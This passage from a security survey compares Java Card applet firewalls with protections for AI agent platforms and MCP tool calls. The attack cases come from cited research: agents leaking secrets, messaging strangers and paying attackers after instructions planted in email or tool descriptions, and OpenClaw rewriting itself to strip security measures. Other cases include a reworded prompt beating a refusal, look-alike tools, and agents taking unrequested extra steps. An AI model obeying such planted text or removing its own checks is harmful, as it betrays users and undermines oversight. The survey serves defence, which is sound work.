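- **OpenClaw** is a general assistant with many features. It has collected more than 100 publicly listed vulnerabilities since its release in November 2025.
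- **IronClaw** is a reimplementation that puts security first.
- **Nanobot** keeps its code small.
- **NemoClaw**, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

They compared the agents against nine protections that are common in operating systems.

| Mechanism | Its job in an operating system | State in the four agents |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware interface | Makes programs use fixed system calls to reach files and devices | Skills can choose their own route. NemoClaw restricts file paths and hides credentials, but a skill can still replace a trusted tool |
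| Process isolation | Gives each program its own memory | Absent: tools share a context window |
| Sandboxing | Hides everything a program does not need | IronClaw confines some tools and NemoClaw the whole agent. Nanobot's sandbox is off by default, and OpenClaw uses none by default |
| Application privileges | Gives each program only the rights it needs | Limited. IronClaw has four broad permissions |
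| Network filtering | Restricts where programs can connect | IronClaw lists permitted addresses for its tools. NemoClaw filters the agent's traffic |
| Language-based hardening | Prevents memory faults through the choice of programming language | IronClaw's core is in Rust, a memory-safe language |
| Small trusted computing base | Reduces the amount of privileged code | Nanobot's core loop has fewer than 6,000 lines |
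| System logging | Keeps a record that attackers cannot alter | Most agents keep plain log files that a malicious skill can overwrite |
| Data execution prevention | Stops the processor from running data as code | No reliable equivalent exists for text that a model reads |

The researchers then tried 16 attacks. In most, the attacker was another person allowed to message the agent, and in the rest the attacker supplied a skill. They reset each agent to the same state before every test and monitored files and network traffic from the Linux kernel, so they did not have to rely on the agent's account of its actions. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. The table gives the successes among the attacks that applied to each agent.

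| Target | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool interface | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Separation of users, skills and memory | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Files and settings behind a sandbox | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Outgoing messages and web requests | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Logs | 2 of 2 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 2 of 2 |
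| All attacks | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user told the agent a secret and another user got it by asking. In the other, the attacker got the agent to message a stranger. OpenClaw also rewrote its own program on request, removing security measures, and ran the altered version after a restart. A monitor that its subjects can edit fails Anderson's requirement that it be tamper-proof.

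IronClaw and Nanobot were each vulnerable to seven attacks, but four others did not apply to IronClaw because it lacked the relevant features. Nanobot's result also depends on the sandbox, which the researchers turned on as its documentation recommends.

Sandboxing was the most effective protection, but what it protected depended on what the sandbox enclosed. IronClaw runs tools in WebAssembly, a format for running code in confinement, so each tool can reach only its workspace and permitted addresses. This confinement does not cover tools that IronClaw calls through a Model Context Protocol server. NemoClaw puts one sandbox around the entire agent, which blocked four of the five attacks on protected files and settings but none of the five on the separation between components inside the agent. A sandbox around the whole agent protects the user's computer from the agent, but not the mail tool's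 data from the travel skill. Java Card's applet firewall provides this second kind of protection between applets on a card.

The main tests used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When the team repeated them with other models, IronClaw's results barely changed. GPT-5.5 stopped one of the seven attacks by returning a redacted version of the secret. Pirch and colleagues conclude that the choice of model has a negligible effect on many of the attacks. The results for OpenClaw are less clear. Only five of the 16 attacks succeeded with GPT-5.5, but the researchers did not rework the prompts that failed. On IronClaw, a simple change of wording had overcome a refusal by Gemini 2.5 Pro. Refusals can lower the number of successful attacks, but an attacker can keep rewording the request.

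### Rules for tool calls

A sandbox limits which resources a tool can reach. Many tasks need a finer rule, such as allowing payments to one airline up to a certain price. In *Agent Safety is a Box*, Brooker argues for enforcing such rules in a gateway outside the agent and blocking every other route to the network. Brooker works on an Amazon product of this kind. The article's sample rule lets a customer-service agent issue a refund only if it is below 500. No prompt can change that limit, but the rule applies to each call separately, so ten refunds of 499 would all pass.

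To limit a total, the monitor must track earlier calls. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps a state s, which might include the amount spent so far. When the agent proposes a tool call t, the monitor suspends it and computes the state that would result, s′ = Δ(s, t). It then applies a policy Π to s′. If the result is Block, the monitor discards s′ and returns the reason to the agent. If the result is Allow, the monitor runs the call and makes s′ the current state.

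Progent's rules specify which tools an agent can call and with what arguments. Like the card, Progent refuses any call that no rule allows. This default is important because lists of forbidden actions are easy to get around. Rashidi reports that in ShellSieve, an automated test of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the type of bypass.

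The card's rules are the same for every applet, but an agent's needs change with the task. In Progent, a language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes updates as the agent learns more. Suppose the user asks the agent to do what Alice's email says. Shi and colleagues work through such a case:

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted on Slack, a workplace chat service. The model proposes permission to read mail and post messages.
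3. The agent learns the user's Slack name, and the model narrows the permission to messages sent to that name.
4. One of the recent emails contains a planted order to forward the inbox to an attacker. No rule allows the agent to send email, so Progent blocks the call.

The attacker could also try to fool the model that updates the policy. Progent therefore passes each update to an SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical formulas can be satisfied. If the old policy already allowed every call that the new one allows, the update is a narrowing and takes effect at once. An expansion needs approval from a person or from a rule chosen in advance. The Progent paper calls this property monotonic confinement. On AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

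Shi and colleagues report that attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another benchmark, the success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both, the agents were about as useful with Progent as without it. However, *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent does not cover the text an agent writes to its user, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. In the Slack example, the policy fixes the recipient but accepts any message, so a planted instruction could still change the summary. The solver can detect when an update adds permissions, but the approver has to judge whether the task needs them.

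Other designs differ in how they express the rules and where they check them. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) uses Datalog, a language for logical rules. Its monitor can add a password to a web request after approving it, so the agent never has to handle the password. *Causality Laundering* (2026) presents ARM, a proxy between the agent and its tool server, and evaluates it against Anderson's three conditions. ARM checks every call only if the agent has no other route to its tools. This is hard to guarantee because newer agents, as Pirch and colleagues observe, increasingly connect to tools directly instead of through the Model Context Protocol.

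*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that checks of this kind can increase the number of tasks an agent completes. The checks are small programs that inspect a tool's arguments and the current database, and they stop mistakes that would silently corrupt the data and make the task impossible to finish.

Writing a correct rule is harder than enforcing it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) defines a formal policy as correct if it yields the same decisions as the original natural-language policy in every state the system can reach. Nobody has a reliable way to check this. Java Card's designers avoided the problem by writing a short set of rules about a fixed list of instructions.

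Even a correct rule can allow an action that nobody wanted. Rashidi cites a study in which agents given harmless tasks took extra steps without being asked. When the researchers removed a sentence defining the task's scope, the rate at which Claude Code, a programming agent, did this rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. The agent had permission for all of those steps. The applet firewall cannot judge whether a permitted call is sensible either, but an applet's code stays the same from one run to the next, while an agent's interpretation of its task can change.

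### Changes between the check and the action

On a card, the virtual machine checks an access as part of the instruction that performs it, so nothing can change in between. An agent may check data in one tool call and act on it in another, which leaves time for the data to change. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use vulnerability. For example, the travel assistant could confirm that the bank details in an invoice file belong to the hotel, then use the file to make the payment after someone has replaced the details.

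Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for such gaps in 66 AgentDojo tasks that needed at least two tool calls. They judged by hand that 56 had a point where a change could invalidate an earlier check. Using GPT-4o, they tried three remedies:

- **Rewriting the user's request** to discourage unsafe sequences reduced the number of tasks with vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.
- **Monitoring pairs of tool calls** detected 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions, but only 14% of those that the agent produced.
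- **Fusing two tools into one operation** cut the average gap from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds in the Slack tasks, because the model no longer had to think between the calls.

With all three remedies combined, the share of executed runs that contained a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%. The study measured opportunities for attack, not successful attacks. Its most effective remedy is the closest to the card's because it removes the model from the interval between the check and the action. A newer model may shorten that interval by responding faster, but the interval remains as long as the model has to respond between the two calls.

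Sometimes a system acts before a check has finished. Rashidi describes two flaws in Claude Code, both now patched, that took effect before the user had confirmed that they trusted a project. One let the agent run the project's code, and the other let a malicious project steal the user's API keys, the secret codes that give access to paid services. Permissions that remain valid after circumstances change have the same weakness, which Rashidi summarises as authorisation that is checked once and trusted forever.

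Combining two calls into one works only if one system controls both. To protect a longer sequence of changes, an applet can open a transaction. The runtime then either keeps all the changes to persistent data or restores the old values, even if the card reader cuts the power halfway through. The transaction stays open when the active firewall context changes, so if the purse deducts a payment and calls the airline's applet to add miles inside one transaction, the card keeps both changes or neither.

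An agent often acts on computers owned by different companies, with no shared transaction and no way to recall a sent email. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) describes designs that tie the decision to the moment an action takes effect. With such a design, the travel assistant could send a request to buy the ticket for at most €400, instead of checking the fare and then buying, and the airline's server would compare the price with that limit as it makes the sale.

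## Opening one interface and identifying the caller

The purse has to report purchases to the airline's loyalty applet so that the cardholder earns miles. Java Card permits this through a shareable interface, a list of methods that one applet opens to applets in other firewall contexts. The airline's applet is the server applet because it offers the method for adding miles, and the purse is its client. Tool calls serve the same purpose on an agent platform, but the model receives the interface as text, and someone other than the caller may have prompted the call.

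### Requesting and calling a shared object

Oracle specifies the exchange between the applets. For the purse and the airline, it works as follows:

1. The airline's programmer lists the methods that other applets may call in an interface that extends `Shareable`, a marker the virtual machine recognises. The airline's applet then creates an object that implements the interface. The object can have other methods and fields, but the firewall closes them to other firewall contexts.
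2. The purse calls a method of the card runtime with the airline's AID and a one-byte parameter that indicates which service it needs.
3. The runtime looks up the AID in its table of installed applets and calls the airline's `getShareableInterfaceObject` method. It passes on the parameter and adds the purse's AID. Because the runtime supplies this AID, the purse cannot put a different one in its request.
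4. The airline's method checks the AID and the parameter. It returns either a reference to the shared object or `null`, which means no object.
5. The purse receives the reference as a plain `Shareable`, with none of the object's methods visible, and casts (converts) it to the airline's interface.
6. The purse calls the method for adding miles. The virtual machine makes the airline's firewall context active, and the method can call `getPreviousContextAID` to find out which applet called it before it does any work.

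In the simplified code below, the airline awards one mile per euro, and `MILES` is a service number the two companies have agreed on.

```java
public interface Miles extends Shareable { void add(short euros); }

// Airline: decide whether to hand over the shared object
public Shareable getShareableInterfaceObject(AID client, byte service) {
    if (service == MILES && client.equals(purseAID)) return milesObject;
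    return null;
}
// Airline: the shared method checks the caller again
public void add(short euros) {
    AID caller = JCSystem.getPreviousContextAID();
    if (caller == null || !caller.equals(purseAID))
        ISOException.throwIt(ISO7816.SW_SECURITY_STATUS_NOT_SATISFIED);
    miles += euros;
}
// Purse: request the object and call it
Miles m = (Miles) JCSystem.getAppletShareableInterfaceObject(airlineAID, MILES);
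if (m != null) m.add(price);
```

The second identity check is necessary because the purse could pass its reference to another applet or leave it in a public static field. The firewall would let any applet holding the reference call `add`, since it only tests whether the method belongs to a shareable interface. The airline's method has to reject unauthorized callers itself.

`getPreviousContextAID` returns `null` when the runtime called the applet, so the code must test for that first. Otherwise, the method returns the AID of the applet that was active at the last change of firewall context, which may not be the caller. If the car-rental applet shared a CAP file with the airline's, a call between them would not change the context. The car-rental applet could then call `add` while handling a request from the purse, and the method would still return the purse's AID.

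A client gets the same `null` for six different reasons:

- no applet on the card has the requested AID;
- the applet shares nothing;
- it does not recognise the client or the parameter;
- it does not share with this client;
- it does not offer this client the requested service;
- its method failed with an uncaught error.

Oracle requires that the client be unable to tell a refusal from a missing applet. Otherwise the car-rental applet could send requests to the AIDs of all the major airlines and work out from the refusals which loyalty schemes the cardholder had joined. But if the server applet can handle only one session and is busy on another channel, the runtime throws a `SecurityException` instead of returning `null`, which reveals that the applet is on the card.

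### Passing data across the boundary

The purse can pass numbers to the airline's method as arguments, but the firewall still stops that method from accessing the purse's objects, even if the purse passes it a reference. The runtime offers three kinds of object that applets can use across the firewall.

Any applet may call an entry point object's methods to request a service from the runtime, but it may not read the object's fields. Before performing the service, the runtime checks that the caller has access to every object it has passed in. Without that check, an applet could pass a reference to the purse's keys and have the privileged runtime copy them. Applets cannot store references to temporary entry points, such as the object that represents the current command, but they can store references to permanent ones, such as the AID objects in the code above.

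Every firewall context can read and write a global array, such as the command buffer. Since version 3.0.4, applets have also been able to create their own global arrays to exchange data. As with the buffer, applets cannot store references to these arrays, but nothing protects the contents while an array is in use.

An array view is more selective. Suppose the purse keeps each purchase in a 40-byte array, with the price in four of the bytes. It can create a read-only view of those four bytes and assign it to the airline by naming the airline's shared object. Only code in the airline's firewall context can then use the view; the purse itself cannot. The view refers to the original memory rather than a copy, so if the purse changes the price, the airline reads the new price. No applet can use a view to create another with a wider range or more rights. The airline cannot store the reference for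 later, but it can copy the price and pass it on.

### Weaknesses in the original design

Java Card 2.1 introduced shareable interfaces. Montgomery and Krishna examined them for Schlumberger, a card maker, and described four faults in *Secure Object Sharing in Java Card* (1999). Their example is a loyalty applet whose single object implements two interfaces. An airline uses one to grant frequent-flyer points, and a purse uses the other to grant loyalty points.

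The first fault is that a client with access to one of an object's shareable interfaces can reach the others. The purse can cast its reference to the airline's interface and award itself frequent-flyer points, because the firewall accepts a call to any shareable interface the object implements.

The server also has no proof of a client's identity beyond its AID. An attacker who loads a rogue applet under the purse's AID, in place of the real purse, receives everything the loyalty applet would give the purse. Montgomery and Krishna considered this a critical problem. The usual solution was to load only applets signed by trusted sources, but they objected that this prevented cardholders from installing their own programs.

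The server accepts only the AIDs it was programmed with, so it rejects a new partner's client written later, even if that client is legitimate. Admitting the client may mean rewriting and reissuing an applet that is already on a great many cards.

The last fault is that objects are difficult to pass between applets. To have another applet encrypt something, a client must supply the data, a key and the choice of method. In version 2.1, it had to send all of this through the command buffer, sometimes over several calls.

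Montgomery and Krishna proposed that each server applet register a delegate, a separate object containing only the methods it wants to share. Any applet could obtain the delegate, so each method would have to perform its own checks. In their example, anyone can read the points balance, but granting points requires knowledge of a secret, and spending them requires a different one. The client proves that it knows a secret without revealing it:

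1. The purse calls the delegate's method for granting points.
2. The loyalty applet's delegate obtains the purse's own delegate from the runtime and sends it a random challenge.
3. The purse encrypts the challenge with the secret and returns the result.
4. The loyalty applet's delegate encrypts the same challenge and compares the results. It forwards the request only if they match.

If the purse sent the secret itself, an applet posing as the loyalty applet could capture it. The scheme also allows for future partners, since a new client needs only the secret, not an entry in a list of AIDs.

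In the sample code, the delegate cuts its link to the loyalty applet after two wrong answers in a row. Any applet can call the delegate, so a hostile one could deliberately answer wrongly twice and shut out every legitimate client. Montgomery and Krishna also suggested investigating whether the runtime needed to compare firewall contexts at all, since the comparison takes time. Without that check, isolation would have depended on Java's language rules alone.

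The 2021 specification still uses the original request method and has no registered delegates. It adds a new mechanism only for the problem of passing data.

| Fault | Position in the 2021 specification | What a server's programmer can do |
|---|---|---|
| One interface gives access to the others | The cast is still legal | Use a separate object for each interface, or check the caller in every method |
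| A rogue applet can take another's AID | The AID is still the only identity the runtime supplies, so security depends on who can load applets | Add a challenge and response to the shared methods |
| The server does not know future clients | The server still compares the client with the AIDs it expects | Accept any AID that begins with a partner's company code, or store the list as data that an authorised command can update |
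| Objects cannot cross | Applets can create global arrays and array views, though other objects remain closed | Share a view of only the bytes the other applet needs |

### Tool calls in the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol, the agent runtime connects as a client to a tool server, a program that offers tools. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the specification, requires each tool to have a name, a description and an input schema, which lists the arguments and their types. For example, the payment tool might accept an amount as a number and a payee as text. If a tool also has an output schema, the server's structured results must match it, and the client should check that they do.

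Like a shareable interface, a typed schema exposes certain operations and hides the rest. The main difference is when the caller chooses an operation. The purse's programmer chose the airline's method while writing the applet, whereas an agent requests a list of tools at run time and the model selects one based on their descriptions.

Tool errors are specific, unlike the card's uniform `null`. A call to a tool that does not exist returns an "Unknown tool" error, and a failed call should return an explanation of what went wrong so that the model can correct it. This makes the agent more useful but gives an attacker more information. A server can at least leave tools off the list for callers who lack permission to use them.

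Access to stored data also works differently. The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (2026) removed sessions, so a tool server can no longer rely on a continuous connection to recognise a shopping basket or an open booking. Instead it returns a handle, a string that the model includes in later calls. The specification describes a handle as "a name, not a capability". A capability is a reference that carries the right to use what it refers to. The server should therefore check the caller's authorisation at each call, much as the airline's method checks the purse's AID. If a server does not authenticate its callers, anyone who learns a handle can use it, so handles should be hard to guess and expire after a limited time. An applet cannot guess a reference, because the language has no way to turn a number into one.

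Each request can also carry the client's name and version. The client supplies these details itself, whereas the card runtime supplies an applet's AID. According to the list of changes published by Model Context Protocol (2026), clients "should" identify themselves, but they are not required to.

Stronger identification depends on credentials, and the July release tightened the rules for them. A client must verify which authorisation server answered it before exchanging a code for access, and it cannot reuse one authorisation server's credentials with another. The release also began phasing out automatic client registration in favour of metadata documents. A client's publisher posts the document at a web address, which serves as the client's identifier. These measures help a tool server establish which application is calling and on whose account, but not which skill, email or stored note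 led the model to make the call.

### Descriptions that steer the model

A tool's description influences an agent because the runtime places it in the context window, whereas the name of a method on a card has no influence on the applet that calls it. Jing and colleagues point out that tool metadata can change the model's preferences before any tool has run.

Tool poisoning is an attack that exploits this. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) defines it as hiding malicious instructions in a tool's metadata, including its parameter specifications. The user may have no chance to notice. One method listed in *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, is to use zero-width characters to conceal text in an otherwise harmless description.

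Filtering out instructions does not solve the problem. *TRUSTDESC* (2026) distinguishes explicit poisoning from implicit poisoning, which contains no instruction but makes a tool sound more capable or reliable than it is. In one example, favourable wording led the model to choose the attacker's tool against the user's request. The paper proposes generating a trusted description instead of relying on the supplier's.

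A poisoned description can even alter calls to another supplier's tool. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports tests in which a malicious description changed the recipient of an email sent with a legitimate tool, although the agent never called the malicious tool. The attack worked in most combinations of models with three coding assistants, Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Cursor and Windsurf hid the details of the call by default, so a user could easily miss the new address. An agent that puts every description in one context window lets each supplier influence calls to other suppliers' tools, whereas an applet on a card gains no influence over calls between other applets by offering a shareable interface.

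The protocol also has annotations, labels that help a client decide when to ask the user for confirmation. One of them marks a tool as read-only. In a post on the limits of annotations, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project acknowledges that a server can label a tool read-only and delete the user's files anyway. It advises developers to treat annotations as hints and to enforce guarantees through network controls or sandboxing.

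Approval can also go out of date. *ETDI* (2025) describes the "rug pull", in which a supplier changes a tool after the user has approved it. In its example, a wallpaper tool keeps its name and version number but begins to search the user's documents for financial terms and upload the files it finds. Clients typically did not recheck the full definition before each call. The protocol has a notification for changes to the tool list, but the tool server sends it, so a dishonest supplier can omit it. A client could store a cryptographic fingerprint of the approved definition and ask the user again if the definition changed. That would catch a rewritten description, but not new code on a remote server if the description stayed the same.

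### Look-alike tools

Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so two suppliers can both offer a tool called `search`. The specification recommends adding a server identifier to the tool's name, but not the server's own name, which may not be unique either.

Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026), in *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, studied what happens when an attacker takes advantage of this. They represent what a client sees of a tool *t* as

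attr(*t*) = {*n*(*t*), *d*(*t*), σ(*t*), *m*(*t*)}

where *n* is the name, *d* the description, σ the input schema and *m* any other metadata. The missing element is *p*(*t*), the verified identity of the provider. An attacker can copy everything in the set without breaking into the legitimate server, the agent or the network.

The researchers connected agents to a legitimate server, which had a tool for fetching and storing data, and to a server controlled by an attacker. The attacker's tool had either the same name as the legitimate tool or an unrelated one. Its description was unrelated, copied, or written to sound authoritative, and its schema either suited the task or did not. They tested the 12 combinations with five language models from different developers.

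The agents were mostly safe when the attacker's tool had little in common with the real one. The worst failures occurred when the name, description and schema all matched the task. Even without a copied name, an authoritative description and a suitable schema could mislead an agent. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often chose the attacker's tool outright, while Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked the user which one to use. Gemini 2.5 Pro did both. Asking is safer, but Anbiaee and colleagues note that a model's caution does not give a tool a verified identity. The user may see the same two names and have no better basis for choosing than the agent did.

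Another approach is to recognise a tool by its behaviour. *ProbeID* (2026) sends a tool test inputs and compares its responses with those expected from the genuine one, ignoring everything the server claims about itself. If a single test exposes an impostor with probability φ, *m* independent tests expose it with probability 1 − (1 − φ)^*m*. The method distinguished rewritten copies of four tools from the originals once the copies began to return different values. These tools only read data and always gave the same answer to the same input. A payment tool changes data and can answer the same input differently, and testing it could cost money.

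### Firewalls between agents

Even a correctly identified supplier can try to manipulate an agent. The travel assistant may have to negotiate with a hotel's agent, which can exaggerate, apply pressure or ask for more personal information than it needs. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) proposes one firewall for incoming messages and another for outgoing data.

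The incoming firewall accepts only a small language designed for the task, L = (K, V, T). K is the set of permitted keys, such as room type and price per night. V gives the allowed values or kind of value for each key, and T sets data types such as numbers and dates. A message passes through three stages:

1. A language model converts the other agent's text into these fields.
2. An ordinary program removes every key and value that the language does not allow. The converter can be fooled, so security depends on this program instead.
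3. Free text that the task cannot do without, such as a hotel's name, is replaced with a label like "hotel_1". The program restores the name when the assistant replies.

The message format has no key for a claim that the offer ends in ten minutes, so the claim never reaches the assistant. The labels resemble references on a card because the assistant can refer to a hotel as "hotel_1" without reading what the other agent wrote in the name field. IsolateGPT also restricts messages to set formats, but it does not remove free text in this way.

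The outgoing firewall reduces the detail in the user's data before it reaches the assistant. A home address becomes "departing from the Paris area", and a list of medicines may become a food allergy if the task concerns only meals. Unlike an array view, which limits which bytes an applet can read but shows those bytes exactly, this firewall can also make a value less precise. It never receives the other agent's messages, so those messages cannot cause it to release more.

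Language models derive the rules for both firewalls from earlier conversations. Abdelnabi and colleagues tested the system on 864 attacks in travel, property and insurance. With GPT-5 as the assistant, the firewalls cut the success rate of privacy attacks from 84% to 10%, and of attempts to manipulate the assistant's actions from 60% to 3%. The assistant completed its tasks at least as well as before. They also compared the design with a filter that either passes or blocks each item of personal data. On a set of travel tasks, 67.3% of privacy attacks succeeded against the filter and 5.5% against the two firewalls. The filter did badly because it passed relevant items in full.

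The researchers examined the remaining failures by hand. Most privacy failures involved too much detail, such as "rock climbing and scuba diving" where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough. About three-quarters of the other failures were sales of unnecessary extras, mainly in insurance. An unwanted add-on with a valid name and price is a legitimate message in the permitted language, and the firewall cannot check whether the user needs it. A false price passes for the same reason. The approach suits narrow tasks best, because a conversation about software or an open-ended problem cannot be reduced to a short list of fields.

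The design assumes that the user's own data is trustworthy. This is a serious limitation for the travel assistant, whose mailbox is full of text that other people wrote.

### The confused deputy

A program is a confused deputy if someone who lacks a permission can get the program to use its own on their behalf. Norm Hardy named the problem in 1988, using the case of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory containing billing records. A user with no access to those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. The operating system allowed this because it checked the compiler's permission to write there.

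The travel assistant can make the same mistake with the payment tool:

1. The user asks it to book a trip to the event in an emailed invitation.
2. The invitation contains a hidden sentence stating that guests must first pay a €300 deposit to a certain account.
3. The model treats the deposit as part of the task and calls the payment tool with that amount and account.
4. The payment company's server checks the credentials, which are genuine and belong to the user's assistant. The arguments fit the schema, so the server makes the payment.

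The server correctly identified the assistant as the caller, so better credentials would not have helped. The assistant had the right to use the payment tool, but it acted on an instruction from the email's sender, who did not. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists this kind of attack, called the confused deputy, in a form that affects proxy servers.

Applets can be confused deputies too, because `getPreviousContextAID` identifies only the immediate caller. If the purse accepted refund requests from the airline's applet, and that applet forwarded requests from the car-rental applet, the purse would receive only the airline's AID. An evaluator can inspect the airline's code before it goes on the card to find out whether it forwards requests, but a model has no fixed code path that determines which requests it will pass on.

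Hardy's remedy was capabilities, which require whoever names a resource to also supply the right to use it. The user could give the assistant a capability to pay one airline up to €400, and the payment tool would refuse any payment without a matching capability. The email could supply an account number but not the right to pay it. Planted text could still make the assistant buy the wrong flight from that airline.

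The card runtime protects itself similarly by checking that a caller has access to every object it passes to an entry point. An agent runtime could apply the same principle to the arguments of a tool call, for instance by letting an email supply a travel date but not a payee's account number. It would need a record of which arguments came from the email, and the model's output does not include one.

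## Following data after access has been granted

A server applet can check who is calling before it releases data, but this access control cannot limit what an approved client does with the data. Information flow control sets rules for where data may go after a client has read it. Researchers worked on such rules for smart cards more than twenty years before others applied them to AI agents.

### A leak built from permitted calls

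The PACAP project used an electronic purse from Gemplus as a realistic test case, and Bieber and colleagues studied the flows between its applets. *Checking Absence of Illicit Applet Interactions* (Huisman, Gurov and colleagues, 2004) describes how one loyalty applet could get a paid service for free on such a card. The lecture slides *Java cards* give the same example with an airline and a car-rental company.

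The purse keeps a table of transactions, and loyalty applets request the entries that earn points. When the table is full, new transactions replace old ones. For a fee, a company can subscribe to a service called `logFull`, which warns the company's applet to collect its entries before they are overwritten. The airline has subscribed, but the car-rental company has not. The two companies are partners, so the cardholder can combine points from both.

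1. The purse calls the airline's `logFull` method.
2. The airline's applet collects its entries by calling the purse's `getTransaction` method.
3. To update the combined balance, the airline's applet calls the car-rental applet's `getBalance` method.
4. The car-rental applet infers that the table is nearly full. Before it answers, it collects its own entries from the purse.

The firewall allows all four calls because each goes through a shareable interface and comes from a caller the server applet accepts. Although the call to `getBalance` has no parameters, the call itself gives the car-rental applet information about the table, and the purse cannot detect this.

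An applet that has been given access to data can also pass it on directly. *Secure Object Flow Analysis for Java Card* (Éluard and Jensen, 2002) gives an example with three applets, Alice, Bob and Charlie. Alice shares a secret only with Bob and checks the caller's AID at every call. Bob then offers Charlie a method that calls Alice's method and returns the result. Alice receives Bob's AID each time, so her check passes. The firewall still checks any attempt to use the secret if it is an object, but not if it is a number, such as the price of a purchase, because a number has no owner.

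### Analysing flows before loading

Bieber and colleagues wanted card issuers to find such flows before they accept a new applet. Their policy gives each applet's methods and attributes a level, which describes who may share the data, and lists the permitted flows between levels. In the lattice, or ordering of levels, shown in *Java cards*, more applets may know data at a lower level, and two applets may exchange only data at their joint level or lower. The airline cannot pass information at the level "purse and airline" to the car-rental applet, because that level does not include the car-rental company.

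The issuer runs the analysis off the card. The analysis replaces each value with its level. It also turns each applet's call graph, a map of which methods call which, into input for a model checker, a program that explores every state a model can reach. Levels are less precise than real data, so such an analysis can reject harmless code. The verifier described in *Java cards*, which executes bytecode on levels instead of values, certifies only secure applets but rejects a few correct ones.

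Éluard and Jensen follow object references more closely. For each variable, their analysis computes a set that includes every object the variable could hold when the applets run. It builds these sets from rules of the form

∀ v ∈ S : cond(v) → Exp ⊆ Var

For every value v in the set S that meets the condition, the variable Var may hold any value the expression Exp can produce. The condition can include the firewall's check, so the analysis adds a flow only where the firewall would permit the instruction. The analysis also examines a method separately for each caller, because a method that checks the caller's AID may return different results to different applets. In the example, it finds that one of Charlie's fields may contain Alice's secret.

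The analysis needs the code of all the applets and runs off the card. Éluard and Jensen had not yet automated it when they published the paper. It also misses a large class of data flows because it reduces numbers and true-or-false values to their types. It can follow a reference to the purse's record of a purchase, but not the price after an applet has copied it out of the record. It misses the `logFull` leak too, since the airline applet passes no object to the car-rental applet.

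Huisman and colleagues instead followed calls and ignored data. Their rule is that a call to `logFull` must not trigger a call to any other loyalty applet. From this they derived one local rule for loyalty applets and another for the purse. During `logFull`, a loyalty applet may call only the purse's two methods for fetching transactions, and those two methods may not call any other applet. An authority can check a new loyalty applet against its local rule without seeing the code of the applets already on the card.

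The local checks took 12 seconds for the loyalty applet and 19 seconds for the purse on a 1.9 GHz Pentium computer. Proving that the local rules were sufficient was much harder. The proof needs the most general applet that obeys each rule, and building the one for the purse took 13 hours. The model checker then failed on the purse example because the applets' interfaces were too large, although it had worked on smaller ones. Even a complete proof would not cover an airline applet that stores what it learned during `logFull` and passes it on in a later call.

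### A contract checked on the card

Off-card analysis is impractical if a phone's SIM receives new applets over the air and their suppliers change partners often. Gadyatskaya, Massacci and colleagues (2012), in *Load Time Code Validation for Mobile Phone Java Cards*, moved a simpler check onto the card. Each CAP file carries a contract that lists the services its applet provides, the services it calls, the applets that may call it and the services it cannot work without. The card checks the contract when it loads the applet:

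1. One program reads the bytecode and finds every `invokeinterface` instruction that calls another applet's service. It rejects the applet if these calls differ from those in the contract.
2. Another program compares the contract with those of the applets already on the card. Each service's owner must have authorised the new applet to call it, and the new applet must have authorised any existing applet that calls its services. The services it requires must also be present.
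3. If both checks succeed, the card adds the contract to its policy. Otherwise it deletes the applet.

Gadyatskaya and colleagues proved that, under this system, an applet can call another applet's method only if the policy authorises the call. The programs took up about 8 KB on a real SIM chip, used a 256-byte buffer for their calculations, and could handle ten applets with up to eight services each. A supplier can also authorise a new partner without reinstalling its applet, which solves the problem of fixed client lists that Montgomery and Krishna described.

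But the contract covers only calls between pairs of applets. If the purse authorises both loyalty applets to fetch their transactions, and the loyalty applets authorise each other to request balances, the card will accept the code that causes the `logFull` leak. The proof also assumes that the bytecode obeys Java's rules. *On Practical Information Flow Policies for Java-Enabled Multiapplication Smart Cards* proposes policies that describe flows instead of calls, again with certification at load time, and demonstrates them on a card with four loyalty applications.

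### From an email to a payment

The hidden request for a deposit in the emailed invitation exploits the same gap, because the travel assistant is allowed to both read the email and use the payment tool. Data can also leak out. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who asks an agent to summarise emails about a project and send the summary to a manager. One of the emails contains an instruction to send the top message in the mailbox to an attacker.

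In either case, the final tool call may contain nothing suspicious. A payment of €300 to a bank account looks ordinary if the user often pays deposits. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of methods for tracing what agents do, emphasises that an action can be harmful because of what influenced it, even if the action's content looks safe.

Since a model chooses its calls while it works, most designs for agents attach labels to data and update them as the task proceeds.

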